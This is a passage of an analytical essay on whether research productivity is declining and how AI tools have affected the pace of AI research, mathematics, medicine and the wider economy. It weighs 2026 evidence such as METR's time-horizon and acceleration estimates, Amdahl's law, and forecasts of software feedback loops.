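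The last row covers the economy as a whole, because research could stay equally productive overall if new fields opened as old ones ran out of ideas, as electricity followed steam. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and equipment doesn't explain. Its growth slowed by a factor of less than two while research effort rose 23-fold. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

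### What counts as one idea

These results depend on how much progress counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate that if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

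They illustrate the problem with an invented case in which the number of wheat researchers stays the same for 40 years. Yields start at 100 bushels an acre, and their annual growth slows from 3% to 2%. Research productivity falls by a third when measured in percentage growth. But 2% of the larger final yield is 5.4 bushels, compared with 3 bushels at the start, so productivity measured in bushels rises by 80%. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages for chips but in years of life for medicine.

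Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is the relevant question for acceleration in the strict sense.

The whole-economy figure also relies on total factor productivity, which is a poor measure of the technology people use. In Italy it has been flat since 1970, although income per person has doubled. But this weakness can't account for the result, because for American research to have stayed equally productive, true growth would have to be 23 times as fast as in the 1930s, and no plausible error in the statistics is that large.

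### Huebner, Gordon and Cowen

Other writers infer a slowdown from the results of research without measuring the effort behind them. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, fitted a bell-shaped curve, much like Modis's, to his count of innovations per person. He concluded that technology was already 85% of the way to an economic limit. On his curve, by 2024 the rate would fall below its Dark Ages peak of three innovations a year per billion people.

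Huebner's source lists 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He takes this as a sign that minor improvements inflate the recent count, which would make the true decline steeper. But editors with other interests could have listed many more advances in software or genetics. World population also grew almost fourfold in the twentieth century, so a constant number of innovations per year would appear as a fall of nearly three-quarters in innovations per person.

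Huebner's second measure, American patents per resident, does not depend on the editors' choices. It peaked in 1916 and then declined, but Reason's *Creative Accounting* pointed out in 2005 that it had recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. By 2019 Americans were receiving about 500 patents a year per million people, well above the old peak of under 400. Patents vary too much in value for this rise to prove that invention had recovered, but a bell curve would have predicted continued decline.

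Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in his 2016 history of American growth that electricity, running water, cars and antibiotics transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970, and that many of those changes, such as replacing horses and outdoor toilets, can happen only once. By his figures, total factor productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. He regarded the faster growth between 1996 and 2004 as temporary.

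The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had used up its "low-hanging fruit", which included free land, the big inventions of the nineteenth century, and the many bright children who had never had much schooling. Sending those children to school put more of the country's existing ability to use, but the country could make that gain only once.

Critics of Gordon and Cowen reply that official statistics barely count free services such as web search and online maps. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson tested whether this could explain the slowdown in productivity growth. He estimated that slower growth since 2004 was costing the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year, far more than published estimates of what free digital services are worth to their users. The size of a country's slowdown was also unrelated to how much it used digital technology. Earlier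 statistics missed much of the value of electric light and antibiotics too, so unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they have grown. Gordon and Cowen seem right that American productivity growth slowed, though not necessarily that it must stay slow.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They analysed citations to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, sorts later papers into three groups:

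CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself.

A paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, because it has in a sense replaced that work. The score moves towards −1 if they keep citing the older work alongside it. With F = 6, B = 4 and R = 10, the score is 2/20, or 0.1.

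A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found more than a million papers and patents with perfect scores. A fault in plotting software had left these off the original charts. They checked random samples of those with no recorded references and found that the databases had missed references for 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents. Such errors were more common among older works. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

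*Nature* published this critique in August 2026, together with a reply from the original team. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) object that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references because such books don't cite earlier work. With a correction for entries without references, Park, Leahey and Funk still find in their own data that the disruptiveness score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a drop they compare with the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

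The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a large decline. A change of 0.082 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but most papers' scores are so close together that it would move a typical paper to the 93rd percentile. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, told their university, VUB in Brussels, that the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) describes another problem with the index. As researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists, a later paper becomes more likely to cite at least one of a given paper's references. B and R then grow and the score falls, even if the research is just as original. The Economist reports that a reanalysis by Petersen and colleagues suggested disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

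On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), co-written by members of the original team, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some studies measure disruption from the text of papers rather than from citations. But studies with similar methods can share an error, and *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) found that none of the well-known indices it tested met both of its standards.

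Even if the decline in the average is real, progress may not have slowed. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. If the number of breakthroughs per year stays constant while the number of papers doubles, the share halves. That would fit Bloom and colleagues' finding that more research produces about the same progress.

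### Harder discoveries or less productive organisations

Researchers could be achieving less because discoveries have become harder to make or because institutions use researchers badly. Yudkowsky suspects institutions are the problem, and blames bureaucracy. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, reports that the White House science office also seems to blame institutions, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make.

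One sign of rising difficulty is that researchers need longer to learn what others already know. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* describes the economist Benjamin Jones's study of Nobel laureates and other great innovators. The average age at which they made their main contribution rose by five or six years per century, and by about eight over the twentieth century after he adjusted for field and nationality. Some of this delay could come from longer degree programmes, an institutional cause that the evidence doesn't rule out.

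Universities and grant committees are harder to blame in the case of chips, because most of the researchers worked for competing companies. But Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and Guzey and colleagues suspect that the chip industry lost its best engineers to software. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay reveals such a loss, because pay varies much less than talent. In 1976, for example, Steve Wozniak was designing the first Apple computers, yet he earned only 22% more at Hewlett-Packard than the average male graduate.

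Crowding, the duplicated work that λ represents, could explain only part of the chip figures. If λ is 0.75, an 18-fold increase in researchers has the same effect as an 8.7-fold increase without duplication, so the growth rate should have risen almost ninefold if ideas had not become harder to find. Crowding alone would have kept the growth rate constant only if the extra researchers had added nothing.

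If research had become worse organised, that could explain the figures, but only if it had cancelled out the extra effort almost exactly for more than 40 years. Rising difficulty explains the steady growth more naturally. If growth speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth slows again until it matches the growth in effort. Bad organisation probably makes research less productive too, but in Jones's equation a single improvement would speed up growth only temporarily.

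How hard new ideas are to find also depends on who is looking. Huebner suggested that his data might reflect a limit of the human brain rather than an economic one, and listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again.

### When growth can still speed up

Technological progress can accelerate even as new ideas become harder to find, if technology also increases research effort. If research effort grows in proportion to technology, A′ in Jones's equation is proportional to A^(φ+λ), as in Ord's version for AI software. Technology then grows hyperbolically if φ + λ is greater than 1, exponentially if it equals 1, and more slowly than exponentially if it is less than 1.

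Bloom and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate φ + λ. In a 2017 draft of their paper, they call the rate at which research gets harder β, and calculate it by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology. For chips, this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. After technology doubles, keeping the growth rate steady takes 2^β times as much effort. If effort doubles whenever technology does, growth speeds up only when β is below 1. With λ at 1, φ + λ equals 2 − β.

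| Field | β | Effort needed after technology doubles | φ + λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.8 |
| Firms, measured by stock market value | 0.9 | 1.9 times | 1.1 |
| Firms, measured by sales | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 11 times | −1.4 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.5 | 23 times | −2.5 |

A lower λ would change the sums but not whether they exceed 1, as long as past growth was roughly steady. Chips pass the test easily, but their growth didn't speed up, because better chips did not bring a proportional increase in chip designers. The number of transistors rose more than a millionfold while research effort rose only 18-fold. For AI software, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, cites an estimate equivalent to a β of 0.8, which also passes.

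Older estimates for whole countries are higher. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists a study by Michael Porter and Scott Stern that put λ at 0.39 to 0.48 and φ at 0.84 to 1.19, for a sum above 1. Another listed study, of the United States and Germany, allows sums from 0.2 to 1.3. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites two reviews of such research, which found that past ideas make new ones only slightly harder to find but that adding researchers brings strongly diminishing returns.

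Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of measure, since many older studies count patents. Doubling the number of patents doesn't necessarily double a country's technology, let alone the research it can afford. A must be measured in units that rise in proportion to research effort for the sum of φ and λ to determine whether growth accelerates, so a sum above 1 for patents isn't enough to predict acceleration.

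Effort can also grow faster or slower than technology. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* separates the direct effect of knowledge on research from its indirect effect through output and research spending. If effort grows as A^k, growth accelerates when φ + k·λ > 1. In Kremer's account of the farming era, a 1% improvement in technology supported about 3% more people, so k was 3. With λ at 1, growth could accelerate whenever φ was above −2, even if ideas were getting harder to find.

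In rich countries today, k is close to zero. Better technology raises national income, but it also raises researchers' pay, so the same share of income pays for about the same number of researchers. Research effort has grown for other reasons, such as larger populations and longer schooling. Davidson describes a balance in which the growing number of researchers offsets diminishing returns, which would explain why growth has been steady instead of accelerating.

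As ideas get harder to find, steady progress therefore depends more on the total amount of thinking, but each addition to that total achieves less. With β at 3.4, if American research effort stopped growing, technology's growth rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.75% a year in about 20 years. Doubling the effort once would raise growth only temporarily, and would eventually leave technology about 23% more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

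## What AI research tools have done to the pace of progress

During the twentieth century, research effort grew mainly because countries had more people and kept them in school longer, and both changes take decades. Companies can now add research labour as fast as they can buy or rent computers to run AI systems. Laboratories, factories, hospitals and laws still change slowly. The past two years are therefore the first good test of how extra thinking affects progress when little else changes. They also test how much each improvement in AI adds to the next, a question Good's argument left open. The test is imperfect because the same companies have also been buying far more computing power for experiments.

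### How long a task AI can finish

In March 2025 the best public AI model had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that it completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 was about seven months. Annual growth has therefore risen from about threefold to about tenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing, but it had not faded by November.

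The figures for long tasks are the least certain. In a January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The measured trend also depended somewhat on which tasks the test included.

Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because the system can get a reliable score after every attempt. Models do worse when success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, but those three mostly covered programming and mathematics.

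In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A success rate near 50% implies a time horizon of roughly two to four hours on this work, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at a success rate of 80%, using horizons projected from benchmark scores. The projected horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The comparison is imperfect because staff choose which tasks to give the agents. If they choose harder tasks as the agents improve, the company's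 figures will understate the improvement.

### From faster tasks to faster AI progress

Finishing tasks faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024, but coding is only part of research, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes. Using standard economic models, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

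AI also changes what people work on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they finished their tasks. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but that nobody would have bothered to build without AI. Counting those days as time saved would exaggerate the benefit. Self-reports can also be wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

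The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of an index combining many AI benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

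Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. The index also has no natural unit, so a different scale could make the acceleration look larger or smaller.

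If overall progress did double, researchers must have sped up by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) The calculation treats an AI system's capability as the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

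Improving software takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of software progress rises with the square root of research labour. A speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times then requires six to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. A tenfold gain for researchers therefore roughly triples the pace of software progress and doubles the pace overall. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, but this is weak confirmation because people have judged such gains badly before.

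### AI labour or more computing power

This reasoning holds only if computing power for experiments has not also started to grow faster. According to the figures in You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A steady fourfold increase every year could support fast progress, but growth in computing power would explain why progress sped up only if that growth had also sped up.

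*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computers on which researchers test their ideas. Once AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments:

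software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies a company's effective labour by four and the company quadruples its computing power to match. Progress is then four times as fast. Without the extra computing power, it would be only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that, after allowing for such purchases, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

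Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. In the formula, each input makes the other more useful, so the extra computers would have achieved less without AI researchers to use them. This matters for forecasting because a company that can't get more chips would gain less from AI labour than Anthropic has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. If other companies published such figures regularly, outsiders could test Tadepalli's explanation.

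The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in August 2026 that its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. On 10 November it moved them much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Everyone who wrote the November update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Because the lab's speed-up is the main evidence for the new forecast, doubts about the size and cause of that speed-up also apply to the forecast.

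### Mathematics

Mathematicians need few physical experiments, so progress in their field nearly isolates the effect of extra thinking. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can ever develop an infinite speed. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of round-the-clock work.

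How much of the thinking came from people is in dispute. In a Live Science report from September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that speeds can become infinite even without an outside force.

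In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's post *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

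These results strongly support the view that more thinking speeds up progress in a field where most of the work is thinking. It is less clear from them whether the thinking has to be better or whether more of it is enough. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, but the October results came mostly from single prompts, which suggests that the model's ability mattered as well as the number of copies.

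Checking is also unusually fast in mathematics. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checkable version of the proof was ready the next day. By the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the October manuscripts came with a computer-checkable proof, which left around 400 papers for people to check.

A proof may also take a long time to affect technology, if it ever does. Engineers simulated airflow around wings for decades without knowing whether the Navier–Stokes equations could produce infinite speeds.

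### Medicine and the slow step

In medicine, thinking is a smaller part of the work. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug against lung scarring, and to design the molecule. The company had a candidate ready for preclinical testing by early 2021, after about 18 months. It dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

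The time from candidate to approval would then be about nine years. Researchers have to follow patients long enough to see whether their lungs keep getting worse, and faster computers don't change how quickly the disease progresses.

A simple calculation shows how far such a step limits progress. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which four are thinking and six are trials. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the four years shrink to about five months. The whole project still takes 6.4 years, so it is only 1.6 times as fast as before. In general, if thinking takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

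overall speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The table applies it to three kinds of work, with shares invented to show the range.

| Speed-up of thinking | Drug development (40% thinking) | AI research (70% thinking) | Mathematics (95% thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1.7 | 3.3 | 19.6 |
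| Unlimited | 1.7 | 3.3 | 20 |

Even if thinking took no time at all, the drug would still need its six years of trials.

Amdahl's law assumes that better thinking can't reduce the need for slow steps, while Cotra's square-root rule assumes that it partly can, for example because researchers can choose experiments more carefully. With a tenfold gain in thinking, the square-root rule gives an overall speed-up of 3.2, close to the 2.7 in the middle column. With a thousandfold gain, the square-root rule gives 32 and Amdahl's law gives 3.3. Data as uncertain as Anthropic's could fit either rule, so a doubling of progress today is weak evidence of what much faster thinking would do.

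Medicine can also improve without trials getting faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better thinking raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, though each would take as long as before. Companies could also run more trials at once if they had enough money and patients. But the length of trials would still limit how quickly one discovery can build on another, which matters most for a feedback loop.

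### Programming and the wider economy

Programming has changed more than most work, but even there a large increase in activity has brought a smaller increase in finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code wasn't obviously worse. However, pull requests have no fixed size, so a developer who has to produce twice as many could split the same work into smaller pieces.

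In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If Amdahl's law describes this, writing code was about 36% of the work behind a release, and releases would rise by only 56% even if coding took no time. Users' attention may also limit the benefit, since a new program is of little use if nobody installs it.

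National statistics show no clear acceleration. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range for the past two years. That is above the average of 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 but below the 2.8% of the post-war decades. The economy grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter. Some of that growth came from building data centres, which counts as output even if the AI they run hasn't yet made anyone more productive.

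Gains from a new technology can also arrive late. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories got their big productivity gain from electricity about 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and methods around electric motors. Weak productivity growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against a speedup in AI research, since any speedup would be recent and involve a small part of the workforce. But it does count against the idea that more capable AI has already sped up production across the economy.

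### Feedback loops against the pace of institutions

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but no system can yet design and build its successor by itself. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops that could follow once AI can do this work:

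- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce abler AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which can run more or larger AI systems.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories.

A round of the software loop could take weeks or months, while new chips and factories take much longer. The software loop could therefore start first, and if it stalled, the chip and factory loops might still speed up progress later.

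Whether the software loop speeds up depends on what Forethought calls r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes 11% less time. The next doubling is shorter again. If r is below 1, which is equivalent to φ + λ being below 1 in Jones's equation, each doubling takes longer than the last.

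Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The loop could also die out by these estimates, since the range for r extends well below 1.

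In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. One reason is the "growing chasm" they see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

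Narayanan had earlier suggested that the outside world also limits how fast AI itself can improve. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers have to test them on real roads to find out how they fail, which takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

This argument is strong for products that people have to trust with their lives or money. It is weaker for the software loop, because an AI company can test a new training method on its own computers without outside permission. Institutions could change slowly while AI research sped up, and 2026 so far looks roughly like that. The loop might still slow down if further progress depends on choosing good research directions, because that work is open-ended and feedback may take months.

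Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The pace of progress could also double just once and then stay at the new rate. If the acceleration instead compounds, Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Developments by late 2027 should therefore show whether that extrapolation was right.
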